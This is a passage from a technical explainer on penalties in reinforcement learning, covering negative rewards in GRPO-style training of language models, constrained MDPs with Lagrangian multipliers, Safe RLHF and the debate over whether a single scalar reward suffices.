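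A baseline can also be too high. In the two-action problem, if the baseline is at least 1 above the one that minimises variance, Chung and colleagues could prove only that the policy comes arbitrarily close to the best one at some point, not that it stays there. A learner that receives only penalties and has no baseline is less likely to settle on a bad action, but it may have trouble settling on a good one.

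### Groups in which every answer fails

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it is a policy whose actions are tokens. For tasks such as mathematics, a program can check the final answer and assign a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 or −1 if it is wrong. Learning a separate value function for the baseline takes a lot of compute and memory, because the value network is often as large as the language model.

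Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids that expense. The model writes a group of G answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

All the tokens in an answer get the same advantage. If one answer in eight is right, the right answer gets an advantage of about 2.47 and each wrong answer gets about −0.35. These numbers are the same whether a wrong answer scores 0 or −1, because subtracting the mean removes any constant added to every score and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale.

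In an all-negative group, every answer receives the failing reward, so the mean equals that reward and the numerator of every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is zero too, but programs add a small number to it to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is therefore zero, and the group doesn't change the model. A larger penalty makes no difference, since −100 minus an average of −100 is still zero. A group in which every answer is right has no effect either, but there the model has less to learn.

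*Don't Waste Mistakes* (Feng, Jain and colleagues, 2025) measured how often all 16 answers to a question were wrong when a model with 8 billion parameters trained on mathematics problems. Nearly 45% of groups were all-negative early in training, and about 35% were at the end. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, 16 independent attempts all fail with probability 0.95¹⁶, or about 44%. At a success rate of 1%, this rises to 85%. GRPO therefore learns least often from the hardest problems, even though generating those answers takes as much compute as generating any others.

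Researchers have tried several ways around this. *NGRPO* (Nan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. DAPO discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, and LUFFY replaces one of the model's answers with one from a stronger model. Feng and colleagues mention a third, which generates more answers to hard questions. None of these methods lets the model learn from a group whose answers are all wrong.

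### An imaginary right answer

Nan and colleagues add an imaginary answer with the highest possible reward to every group when they calculate the mean and standard deviation of the rewards. If eight wrong answers score 0 and the imaginary one scores 1, the mean is 1/9 and the standard deviation is 1/3, so each wrong answer gets an advantage of −1/3. The imaginary answer has no text, so the model can't learn from it directly.

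The table compares the two methods for groups of eight, using the sample standard deviation, which reproduces the figures that Nan and colleagues give.

| Right answers out of 8 | GRPO: right | GRPO: wrong | NGRPO: right | NGRPO: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | −0.33 |
| 1 | +2.47 | −0.35 | +1.76 | −0.50 |
| 7 | +0.35 | −2.47 | +0.33 | −2.67 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

GRPO's advantages add up to zero in every group, whereas NGRPO's add up to less than zero unless every answer is right. This makes the learner less committed to any one answer, but constantly pushing it away from its own answers can make training unstable. Nan and colleagues therefore also change the limits on how far one round of updates can move a token's probability, so that updates stop once they have lowered it by 16% or raised it by 24%.

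The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and tested it on three sets of mathematics problems. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is right. On AIME 2025, a hard competition with 30 problems, pass@1 was 10.9% with NGRPO and 10.0% with GRPO. Pass@256 was 60.0% with NGRPO and 53.3% with GRPO, a difference of two problems. On the larger MATH test set, pass@1 was 76.7% with NGRPO and 76.2% with GRPO, and an older method, PPO, did slightly better than both. NGRPO had the best overall score on all three tests, but its lead was small.

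Uniform penalties also have limits. If each complete answer counts as one action, penalising a wrong answer by 1 makes the update formula raise the preference for a right answer by that answer's own probability. A right answer with a probability of 0.2 gains 0.2, but one with a probability of 0.0001 gains only 0.0001, while another wrong answer with a probability of 0.3 gains 0.3. If the model never produces a right answer, the uniform penalties cancel on average and the preferences only drift at random. In a real model, penalising one answer also changes similar ones, so the outcome is harder to predict. But the calculation suggests that a uniform penalty helps most with problems the model can already solve sometimes.

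### Larger penalties for more confident mistakes

Feng and colleagues give different penalties to the wrong answers within a group. They derive these from the task of predicting whether an answer is right. Suppose a question has six possible answers, two of which are right. An ideal policy could give each right answer a probability of 1/2 and the others 0. Dividing these probabilities by D = 1/2 gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which are the correct predictions. Feng and colleagues therefore treat π/D as the model's prediction that an answer is right, and fit it to the checked answers by maximum likelihood, the standard statistical method. The resulting update gives a right answer a reward of 1 and a wrong answer a reward of

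−π / (D − π)

The penalty grows rapidly with the probability the model assigns to a wrong answer. With D = 1/2, a wrong answer gets about −0.02 at a probability of 0.01, −0.25 at 0.1, and −1.5 at 0.3.

Feng and colleagues make several changes to the formula so that it works in practice. The probability of a long answer is tiny because it is the product of its token probabilities, so they use the geometric mean of those probabilities instead. D is unknown in an all-negative group, so they set it to twice the highest confidence there. They also divide each penalty by the number of answers in the group, subtract the group's mean, and give all-negative groups a quarter of the normal weight.

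Suppose four wrong answers have confidences of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. D is 1.6, and the rewards are about −0.25, −0.19, −0.15 and −0.11. After subtracting the mean, the advantages are −0.07, −0.02, +0.03 and +0.06. The two least confident answers have positive advantages, so this method makes them more likely even though the checker marked them wrong. This spreads the model's attempts over more answers, as intended, but the method relies on variety being useful in itself.

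The method raised pass@1 on MATH from 54.1% to 56.6% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 67.1% to 68.6% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaged over two training runs. Pass@16 rose by 2.6 and 1.8 points, respectively. The gains were larger on harder problems, as one would expect if they came from all-negative groups. In separate tests, changing only those groups also produced strong improvements. Feng and colleagues compared their method with GRPO but not with NGRPO, so it isn't clear whether varying the penalty works better than keeping it uniform.

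### A fixed penalty

The simplest remedy is to stop comparing answers with their group. Nan and colleagues describe a version that gives every wrong answer an advantage of −1 and every right answer 0.1. Wrong answers in an all-negative group then have as much effect as wrong answers in any other group.

They found that training could collapse under this scheme. In one run, the number of questions for which every answer was right fell sharply, while the number of wrong answers rose sharply. Training became less stable as the penalty grew relative to the reward for a right answer, but reducing the penalty also reduced exploration. They cite similar results by Xiong and colleagues for REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. REINFORCE performed nearly as well as GRPO if it either normalised the advantages or left out all-negative groups, and much worse if it did neither.

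Other runs with the same fixed advantages stayed stable, and in Nan and colleagues' own comparison that scheme came second to NGRPO on one of the three tests. A fixed penalty can therefore work well, but it can also make training unstable, a risk that GRPO avoids by ignoring failed groups.

### Reinforcing the less bad failure

When rewards have more than two levels, GRPO can reinforce failed answers. If every answer in a group gets a negative reward but some fail worse than others, the advantages are not all zero, and the milder failures get positive ones.

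Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, met this problem when they trained models to judge which of two proposed solutions was correct. The model rated each solution, and its reward depended on the difference between the ratings:

- 1 if it rated the correct solution much higher
- 0.5 if it rated it slightly higher
- −1 if the ratings were equal or slightly the wrong way round
- −2 if they were badly the wrong way round

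In one of their examples, the model chose the wrong solution and received −1. The group's mean reward was −1.125, as it would be if seven of eight answers got −1 and one got −2. The failed answer therefore had an advantage of +0.125, so GRPO made it more likely. In one representative batch from early in training, 18% of the answers were failures with positive advantages.

Their correction is to stop the baseline from falling below the lowest reward that counts as correct:

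b = max(threshold, mean of the group's rewards)

With a threshold of 0, the failed answer has an advantage of −1, and the worse one has −2. Once the group's mean rises above 0, the method works like GRPO, so it still makes better correct answers more likely and worse ones less likely. About 30% of samples used the group's mean as their baseline early in training, rising to 80% later.

The models trained this way scored slightly lower than those trained with GRPO on the kind of task they had trained on, and slightly higher on another kind. Models trained to judge computer programs averaged 65.5% on further programs, against 67.1% with GRPO, and 61.7% on mathematics, against 60.2%. Models trained on mathematics scored about 1.5 points lower on mathematics but only 0.2 points higher on programs. These results modestly support the claim that the correction helps models generalise.

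Whether reinforcing the less bad failure is a mistake depends on what other rewards are possible. If −1, −2 and −3 are the only possible rewards, the learner should move towards −1, and a baseline equal to the average reward achieves this. In the judging task, a reward of 1 is possible, and a model that learns to be mildly wrong may get no closer to being right. Garg and colleagues recommend their threshold only where correctness is objective and the graded rewards don't reliably reflect it. If partial credit measures progress towards a solution, favouring milder failures could be useful.

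The correction also has a limited effect, because a fixed baseline of 0 doesn't change the direction of the average update. In the example with three actions, the preference for the least bad action rose by 0.35 on average, even though each use of that action lowered the preference for it. A model with a threshold of 0 therefore still shifts, on average, from severe failures towards mild ones. But it no longer directly raises the probability of a failed answer, so a group of poor answers can't make the model commit to one of them.

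### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, went further and trained models only on their mistakes. Each wrong answer earned a reward of −1, and right answers had no effect. For comparison, they also trained models only on right answers. They used 7,500 training problems from MATH, and the models generated eight answers to each problem in a batch. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in per cent.

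| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

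On MATH, a model trained only by penalising wrong answers came within a point of the standard methods at pass@1 and solved as many problems in 256 attempts as the untrained model. Training only on right answers improved the first attempt but made the answers less varied, and with four or more attempts this model did worse on MATH than the untrained one. On AIME, the differences at 256 attempts are again only a few problems out of 30.

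It may seem odd that the two kinds of training give different results at all. The probabilities of right and wrong answers add up to 1, so lowering the total probability of wrong answers by some amount means raising that of right answers by the same amount. As Zhu and colleagues write them, the two objectives differ only by a constant, so with unlimited samples they would call for the same update. (Details of the training programs, such as averaging over the tokens in an answer, make the equality inexact.)

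The methods differ in their baseline. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, training only on right answers is equivalent to using a baseline of 0, and training only on wrong answers to using a baseline of 1. The mixture in the last row, which Zhu and colleagues call Weighted-REINFORCE, is equivalent to using a baseline of about 0.91, apart from a change of scale. The results fit what Chung and colleagues found in much simpler problems. With the lowest baseline, the model quickly concentrated on the right answers it had happened to find, while with the highest, its answers stayed almost as varied as before training.

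Zhu and colleagues attribute the success of negative training to where the removed probability goes. Suppose a model is choosing among three possible next tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If it picks the most likely token and the answer turns out wrong, the preferences change by −0.5, +0.3 and +0.2, as in the first example of this section. The lost probability goes to alternatives that the model already rated as plausible, and the more likely one gains more. Two other features help preserve the model's existing knowledge. A token with a probability of 0.99 loses only 0.01 in preference, so wrong answers don't make the model forget ordinary grammar. The updates also stop once the model no longer makes mistakes on a problem.

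This explanation implies that the method depends on what the model had already learned, and a second experiment supports this. Qwen3-4B can reason at length before answering, but Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it with that mode switched off. Training on wrong answers raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it achieves with the mode on. GRPO did equally well, while training on right answers alone didn't help. The model evidently had the ability already, and the penalties brought it out. Neither experiment shows that penalties can give a model an ability it lacks.

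### Does the removed probability go to better answers?

The same formula shows how a penalty can make another wrong token more likely. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model picks the third and gets a penalty of 1. At a learning rate of 1, the probabilities become about 0.62, 0.31 and 0.07. Almost all the lost probability goes to the token that was already most likely. This is an improvement if that token is right, but if it is also wrong, the model becomes more confident in a mistake, at least until it picks that token and gets a penalty for it.

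Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, tested whether these small shifts add up to a consistent direction. They took the answers a model gave at the end of training to questions it had not trained on, and calculated whether updates from penalties at earlier stages of the same run made those answers more or less likely.

With penalties alone, the updates moved the model towards its final answers throughout training. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' account, although the test used a method for removing unwanted information from a model, not for solving mathematics problems. With PPO and GRPO, updates from positive advantages moved the model towards its final answers, while those from negative advantages moved it away. Wang and colleagues suggest that penalties in these methods mainly keep the model exploring. Their measurements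 are consistent with this, but moving away from the final answers doesn't prove that the model was moving towards better ones. These results support the redistribution explanation for training on penalties alone, but it may not apply to the mixed methods that most people use.

It also matters which wrong answers the model learns from. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a separate model to write convincing wrong answers. It got the highest reward when its answer was well formed and persuasive but wrong, and a penalty when the format was bad. They then used these answers for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one to prefer and one to reject. In three models that had already been trained with reinforcement learning, only the convincing wrong answers improved the average score every time. For one of the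 models, the average gain over seven tests was about two points.

This result fits the confidence weighting by Feng and colleagues, since both methods concentrate on convincing mistakes. But DPO pairs each rejected answer with a right answer to the same question, so the result doesn't show that convincing mistakes would help a model that has only failures to learn from.

### When penalties damage a model

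The probability of a right answer can't rise above 1, but Wang and colleagues point out that the logarithm of a wrong answer's probability can fall without limit, and that lowering it gives the model no target. In the softmax formula, a penalty of 1 lowers the preference for a wrong answer by more as the answer becomes rarer. The preference falls by 0.5 when the answer's probability is 0.5, and by 0.99 when its probability is 0.01.

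This does little harm if the model learns only from answers it has just written. An answer with a probability of 0.01 comes up about once in 100 attempts, so its average change per attempt is only about −0.01. The danger is greater with stored answers, or answers from another model. The training program can then keep penalising an answer long after the model has stopped giving it, which moves probability to other answers. Feng and colleagues cite work by Arnal and colleagues, who found that reducing the weight of negative samples can help when the answers come from a different policy. The information-removal method that Wang and colleagues tested similarly gives less weight to an answer once its probability has fallen well below its original level.

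The collapse under a fixed penalty shows that fresh answers aren't always enough. When most of the answers in a batch are wrong, nearly every update makes a wrong answer less likely without making any particular answer more likely. The three remedies for all-negative groups handle this differently. NGRPO penalises a wrong answer less in an all-negative group than in a group with one right answer, and limits how far each update can move the model. Feng and colleagues make the advantages in a failed group add up to zero and give them less weight. Zhu and colleagues report good results without either safeguard, but their base model already solved 63% of the MATH test problems at the first attempt, so it probably faced fewer failed groups than a weaker model would.

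Researchers also differ on when penalties should be strongest. NGRPO adds the most pressure when a group has done badly, so that the model looks for new solutions. Wang and colleagues tried several schedules, including one that strengthens the penalties as the model solves more groups completely, to keep it exploring once it is succeeding. Their adjusted versions of GRPO scored higher than the standard one on tool use and mathematics, averaged over three runs. The two ideas don't strictly conflict, because NGRPO adjusts the advantages within a group, while Wang and colleagues change the weight of penalties over the course of training. But neither team tested its rule against the other's, and none of the language models in these experiments had more than about nine billion parameters.

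## Should harm be a penalty in the reward or a separate limit?

So far every penalty has been part of the reward, which lets an agent accept a larger penalty in one place if it gains enough in another. That makes sense for wasted time or fuel. If the penalty stands for harm to people, a designer may prefer to set a separate limit on harm that applies however much the agent could gain by exceeding it.

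Constrained MDPs, the subject of a 1999 book by Altman, do this by counting a cost separately from the reward. With a single cost, the problem is to

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ b

Here R(π) is the expected total reward of the policy π, C(π) is its expected total cost, and b is the budget. The limit applies to the average over many episodes, so the cost of a single episode can be higher than b.

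### The best policy may be a coin toss

Suppose a delivery robot can drive through a crowded hall or take a longer way round. It receives a reward of −1 per minute, and a separate cost rises by 1 each time it forces someone to step aside. Policy A goes through the hall and has an average return of −4 and an average cost of 8. Policy B takes the longer way and has an average return of −10 and an average cost of 2. The cost limit is 5.

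Policy A breaks the limit, while B's average cost is less than half the limit. The best policy is to choose between them with a fair coin toss before each trip, which gives an average return of −7 and an average cost of exactly 5. Choosing A more often would break the limit, and choosing it less often would lower the return. In an ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions, at least one of the best policies involves no randomness, but a limit on average cost can make randomness necessary.

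Now suppose the designer drops the limit and subtracts a fixed multiple of the cost from the return.

| Weight on the cost | Score of A | Score of B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −8 | −11 | A |
| 1 | −12 | −12 | A, B or any mixture |
| 2 | −20 | −14 | B |

The best policy always chooses A if the weight is below 1 and always chooses B if it is above 1. At a weight of 1, the fair coin toss is among the best policies, but so is always choosing A, which has a cost of 8. A fixed penalty can therefore express how much return one unit of cost is worth, but not that the average cost must stay at or below 5.

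The weight at which the two policies tie also depends on numbers the designer may not know before training. If A's return were −1 instead of −4, they would tie at a weight of 1.5, so a weight of 1.2 would select A instead of B.

### Adjusting the weight during training

The usual way to solve a constrained MDP is to let the program find the weight. It uses the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − b)

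where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is never negative. The program looks for the policy that makes L as large as possible when λ is chosen to make L as small as possible. If a policy exceeds the budget, a growing λ can push L down without limit. If a policy stays within the budget, the smallest L is its return, at λ = 0. The search therefore rules out every policy that exceeds the budget and ranks the others by return.

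For any fixed λ, the term λb is the same for all policies. Finding the best policy is then ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc, as *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) points out. This leads to a loop with three steps, known as a primal-dual method:

1. Improve the policy for the reward r − λc.
2. Measure the policy's average cost.
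3. Add η(C(π) − b) to λ, where η is a step size, and replace the result with zero if it is negative.

The multiplier rises while the cost is over the budget and falls while it is under. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation". The table starts at λ = 0, uses a step size of 0.1, and assumes that the robot finds the best policy in every round.

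| Round | λ | Policy | Cost | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | 8 | +0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | A | 8 | +0.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | A | 8 | +0.3 |
| 4 | 0.9 | A | 8 | +0.3 |
| 5 | 1.2 | B | 2 | −0.3 |
| 6 | 0.9 | A | 8 | +0.3 |
| 7 | 1.2 | B | 2 | −0.3 |

From round 4 on, the robot alternates between A and B. Over the first 100 rounds it uses A 52 times and B 48 times, for an average cost of 5.12 and an average return of −6.88. Both averages approach those of the fair coin toss as the rounds continue. But if the designer stops after round 100 and keeps only the latest policy, the robot will always drive through the hall, at a cost of 8. For this reason, the algorithm in Liu, Li and Yang's *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) returns a random mixture of all the policies it has produced.

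At λ = 1, both A and B have a Lagrangian of −7, which is also the best return within the budget. This equality is called strong duality. *Finite-Time Guarantees* proves it for agents that see only part of the state. The paper also proves an upper bound on the multiplier the program has to search for.

### Too small a penalty, or too large

The robot could also have a third option, staying in its depot, where it delivers nothing, for a return of −20, and gets in nobody's way, for a cost of 0. With a weight below 1, the best option is still A. Between 1 and 5 it is B, and above 5 it is the depot. A designer who chooses a very large weight to be safe therefore gets a robot that does no harm but never delivers anything. With the budget of 5, the best policy is still the fair coin toss between A and B.

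Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports results for agents trained with a range of penalty weights in SafeLife, a test environment based on Conway's Game of Life. Agents move through a grid of living patterns and lose points for side effects, meaning damage to patterns unrelated to their task.

In the first task, agents had to create new patterns in marked squares. Some weights gave moderately high rewards and others gave few side effects, but none gave both. The overall score was

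75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects

An agent that does nothing for 1,000 steps scores zero under this formula. Every trained agent in the sweep scored below zero, so doing nothing would have scored higher.

The second task, removing patterns, was easier, and all weights well below 0.35 gave similar results. Above about 0.35, performance fell quickly, and side effects soon dropped to almost nothing because the agents had given up on the task. No intermediate weight gave a good compromise, since side effects fell only after performance did.

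The abrupt change resembles the robot's switch from one policy to another, but the robot always has the best policy for its weight. The SafeLife agents near the threshold did badly on both counts, which suggests that they had not learned the best trade-off available. The third task supports this reading. Agents had to reach an exit through either fragile green patterns or robust yellow ones, and they did not reliably learn to take the yellow route at any weight. Larger penalties reduced the damage, but it remained substantial. A limit might not have helped, because the agents never learned to tell the two kinds of pattern apart. The sweeps compared only fixed penalties, so they show that tuning a penalty can fail but not that a constrained method would have succeeded.

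### The case for limits in neural networks

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, argue that designers should use a limit whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. Their first argument uses a small problem that no fixed penalty weight solves correctly. The task is to minimise cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit, for x between 0 and π/2. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is x = π/6, where cos x is about 0.87. Minimising cos x + c sin x instead, where c is the penalty weight, gives x = π/2 for any c below 1, which breaks the limit, and x = 0 for any c above 1, which is stricter than necessary. At c = 1, both of these values minimise the sum.

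This is the robot's problem again, except that the right answer is a single point rather than a mixture. Choosing randomly between the two ends would average 0.5 on both functions, which meets the limit and is better than 0.87. A mixture is easy to arrange for a robot that makes many trips, but less useful when a company needs one trained network that meets a requirement every time.

Their second argument is that penalties take more work to tune. In one experiment, a network had to keep at most half of its parameters. Finding the right penalty took seven complete training runs, while a constrained method can solve the same problem in one. In another experiment, the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 values spanning six orders of magnitude, first as fixed penalty weights and then as step sizes for the multiplier. None of the penalty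 weights hit the 70% target. The 14 smallest left the probability between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. With the multiplier, 15 of the 20 step sizes hit the target, and accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the closest penalty that met the requirement.

They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable penalty. The multiplier has the advantage of working with many step sizes, because the step size only affects how the program solves the problem. Changing the penalty weight changes which problem it solves. The multiplier also added only about 5% to the training time in this experiment and under 2% in the one on network size.

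The third argument concerns accountability. Anyone who reads the specification can see when a company relaxes a stated limit from 5 to 6. Lowering a penalty weight from 1.2 to 0.9 looks like routine tuning, even though it raises the harm in the robot example from 2 to 8.

These arguments apply to penalties on the whole cost. Ramirez and colleagues exempt older methods that penalise only violations. Such a penalty works for the robot, because any fixed weight above 1 on the part of the average cost above 5 makes the fair coin toss the best policy. But this penalty depends on the average over all trips, so the designer cannot simply write it into the reward for each step.

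They also accept that penalties are better for preferences with no clear threshold, and that a constrained method can oscillate or fail to converge. A network that meets a limit on its training data may exceed it on new data, but so may one trained with penalties. Their case is convincing when someone can name the acceptable level of harm, but otherwise choosing a limit may be as arbitrary as choosing a penalty weight.

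### An average can hide severe harm

The fair coin toss meets the budget of 5 even though half of all trips cause a harm of 8. A policy that causes a harm of 100 on 5% of trips and none on the rest also meets it, because the average is still 5. A limit on the average is reasonable for harms that add up, such as pollution or minor delays, but it gives little protection against a rare disaster.

A designer can instead limit the cost of each trip. If A always costs 8 and B always costs 2, the robot must then always choose B. A fixed penalty can express this limit fairly well. If the penalty applies to each trip's cost above 5, any weight above 2 selects B. The state then has to include the cost so far, since the reward depends on it. When chance affects the cost, though, a finite penalty still allows some risk of breaking the limit if the gain is large enough. (Measures of tail risk, which consider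 only the worst outcomes, are another option.)

Other methods set a limit for each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses methods in which a neural network produces a separate multiplier for every state, so the weight on harm can be high near a crowd and low in an empty corridor. But changing the network for one state also affects the multipliers for others, which makes their usual oscillation worse.

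### Methods for large policies

In the table of the robot's first seven rounds, the program is assumed to find the best policy each time. A neural network's policy changes only a little in each round, and the multiplier keeps rising until the cost falls below the limit. By then the multiplier may be much too high, so the agent becomes overcautious, the multiplier falls too far, and the cost rises again.

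Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, builds the limit into each policy update. It looks for a small change to the policy that improves the return while keeping the predicted harm within the limit. The predictions are approximations that are reliable only near the current policy, so the actual harm can still exceed the limit.

PPO-Lagrangian is a simpler method that modifies PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, by replacing the advantage with the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage. Ray and colleagues used it in 2019 with Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, and *CSPO* (2026) calls this kind of update the canonical first-order approach. It needs only small changes to existing code, but it has the same oscillation.

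In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed a remedy from control engineering. The ordinary multiplier adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. They added a proportional term, which responds to the present violation, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the cost is changing. If the cost rises from 3 to 4 with a limit of 5, the ordinary multiplier keeps falling because the cost is still under the limit. The derivative term raises the weight before the agent crosses the limit.

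Ramirez and colleagues tested a version with the first two terms on their problem with cos x and sin x, where the ordinary update doesn't converge. With enough damping, it found the right answer at all eight limits they tried. This is clear evidence that feedback control can fix the oscillation, though the problem has only one variable. The extra terms also add settings to tune, which makes a multiplier somewhat less convenient.

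More recent methods update the multiplier differently. According to *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the C-PG method makes the final policy converge, which removes the need to mix earlier policies. The paper's own method calculates a new multiplier from a fixed batch of experience by solving a one-variable problem, instead of adjusting the old one by a small step.

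Most of these methods meet the limit only at the end of training. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) present a method meant to keep expected harm within the limit in every training episode. Their program draws many possible models of the environment that fit its data, and accepts a policy only if it meets a slightly tighter limit in all of them. As data accumulate, the models agree more closely and the program can accept a wider range of policies. They prove that the method works with high probability and demonstrate it on a real robot. The proof assumes that at least one policy is safe under every model that was plausible at the start, which requires considerable prior knowledge of the environment. It can also require a very large number of models, though far fewer were enough in practice.

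### Safe RLHF

Language models usually learn from human feedback through a single reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. An answer can be both helpful and harmful, and a single score doesn't show when the two conflict. *Safe RLHF* (2023), by Dai and colleagues, trains a reward model on people's comparisons of how helpful answers are, and a cost model on separate comparisons of how harmful they are. The language model is then trained with PPO-Lagrangian to maximise its average reward while keeping its average cost within a limit.

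*BeaverTails* (2023) reports that after this training, a cost model tended to rate the language model Alpaca-7B's answers to prompts designed to provoke harmful responses as less harmful. The result depends on how well the cost model recognises harm. The limit also applies to the average cost, so a few very harmful answers could pass among many harmless ones.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that *Safe RLHF* does not guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and proposes an alternative that guarantees this with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor, RAD, which addresses the weakness of averages more directly by constraining the whole distribution of costs. The 2026 paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and trades off reward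 against cost while the model is writing its answer.

Despite the argument for adaptive weights, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty for aligning language models. As the robot example shows, whether a fixed penalty can enforce a limit depends on whether it applies to the whole cost or only to the part above the limit.

### The price of allowing no violation

Liu, Li and Yang calculate how much more experience a learner needs if its final policy may not exceed the budget at all. Each episode has H steps, and rewards and costs are between 0 and 1 per step. There are S states and A actions. The learner should return a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best possible. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of episodes it needs is

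- SAH³/ε² if the average cost may exceed the budget by ε
- SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) if it may not exceed the budget

Here ζ is the largest margin by which any policy can stay under the budget. In the robot example, ζ is 3 because B has a cost of 2. If each episode lasts 20 steps, the second number is about 44 times the first (H²/ζ² = 400/9). With a margin of 0.5, it would be 1,600 times the first.

The extra factor of H²/ζ² arises because the learner has to estimate costs more precisely. To avoid any violation, it aims for a slightly tighter budget, b − Δ. The best policy for the original budget can meet the tighter one if the learner replaces it with the safest policy in a fraction Δ/ζ of episodes. This loses at most H in each of those episodes, or HΔ/ζ on average. To keep the loss below ε/2, the learner sets Δ to ζε/(2H). For the robot with ε = 0.5, this gives Δ = 0.0375, so it must estimate its costs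 to within a few hundredths instead of half a unit. The number of episodes grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, which gives the factor.

The first number matches the known minimum for problems without a constraint, so learning under a limit with a small tolerance is no harder, up to constant and logarithmic factors, than learning without a limit. The second number matches a lower bound that holds even for learners that can test any action in any state. The number of episodes grows without bound as ζ approaches zero. If even the safest policy exceeds the budget, the learner cannot meet the limit.

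"No violation" here means only that, with high probability, the average cost of the policy the learner returns at the end is within the budget. The learner can still exceed the budget during training, and the final policy can exceed it in individual episodes.

### Is one number enough?

Constrained MDPs matter to the dispute over Sutton's reward hypothesis, the claim that a single reward can capture any goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* proves that a reward based only on the latest experience is enough exactly when the designer's preferences satisfy five axioms. Limits on average cost violate two of these axioms, independence and continuity, as the robot example shows.

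Independence implies that someone who prefers B to A must also prefer B to a coin toss between A and B. Under the budget of 5, the designer prefers B to A because A breaks the limit, but prefers the coin toss to B because the toss has a return of −7 and B has a return of −10. No single score can produce both preferences, since the average of two scores is never higher than the larger one.

The designer ranks the fair coin toss first, B second and A last, so continuity requires some mixture of the coin toss and A to be exactly as good as B. But adding even a tiny chance of A takes the average cost above 5 and makes the mixture worse than B. Without that added chance, the coin toss is better than B, so no mixture is exactly as good as B.

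Defenders of a single reward can reply that this counts against the limit, because it is strange to accept an average harm of 5 and reject 5.001 whatever the gain. They can add that if harm matters, the designer should say how much by giving it a weight. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in 2021 that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk. They preferred general methods based on a single reward to separate methods for special cases.

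*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) responds directly to them and rejects the view that agents with several objectives are a special case. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that using a single reward assumes the designer can compare any two outcomes and measure all values on one scale. For the robot, someone would have to decide how many minutes of delay are as bad as one injury. A person who cannot decide that may still be able to set a maximum number of injuries.

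*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that the difficulty extends beyond harm. Some tasks can't be captured by the usual kind of reward, which depends only on the current state and action. For example, suppose an agent moves between two states, with the same two actions in each, and should take a different action in each state, but either action can go with either state. If a reward makes both ways of doing this optimal, then each action is optimal in each state, so taking the same action in both is also optimal. Adding the earlier choice to the state solves this problem. The paper also gives an efficient way to check whether a suitable reward exists and to construct one if it does.

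The two sides disagree more about which preferences are reasonable than about the mathematics. A law or contract can impose a limit on an average even if the limit violates the axioms, and the agent's designer then has to meet it. The multiplier methods still give the agent an ordinary single-number reward in each round, r − λc, and use the limit to determine λ.

### Language-model agents that break stated limits

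Most users of language models state limits in words. A rule in a prompt is part of the model's input text, and how much it affects the model's behaviour depends on training. The rule is not a constraint in the mathematical sense, because no part of the program excludes the actions that break it.

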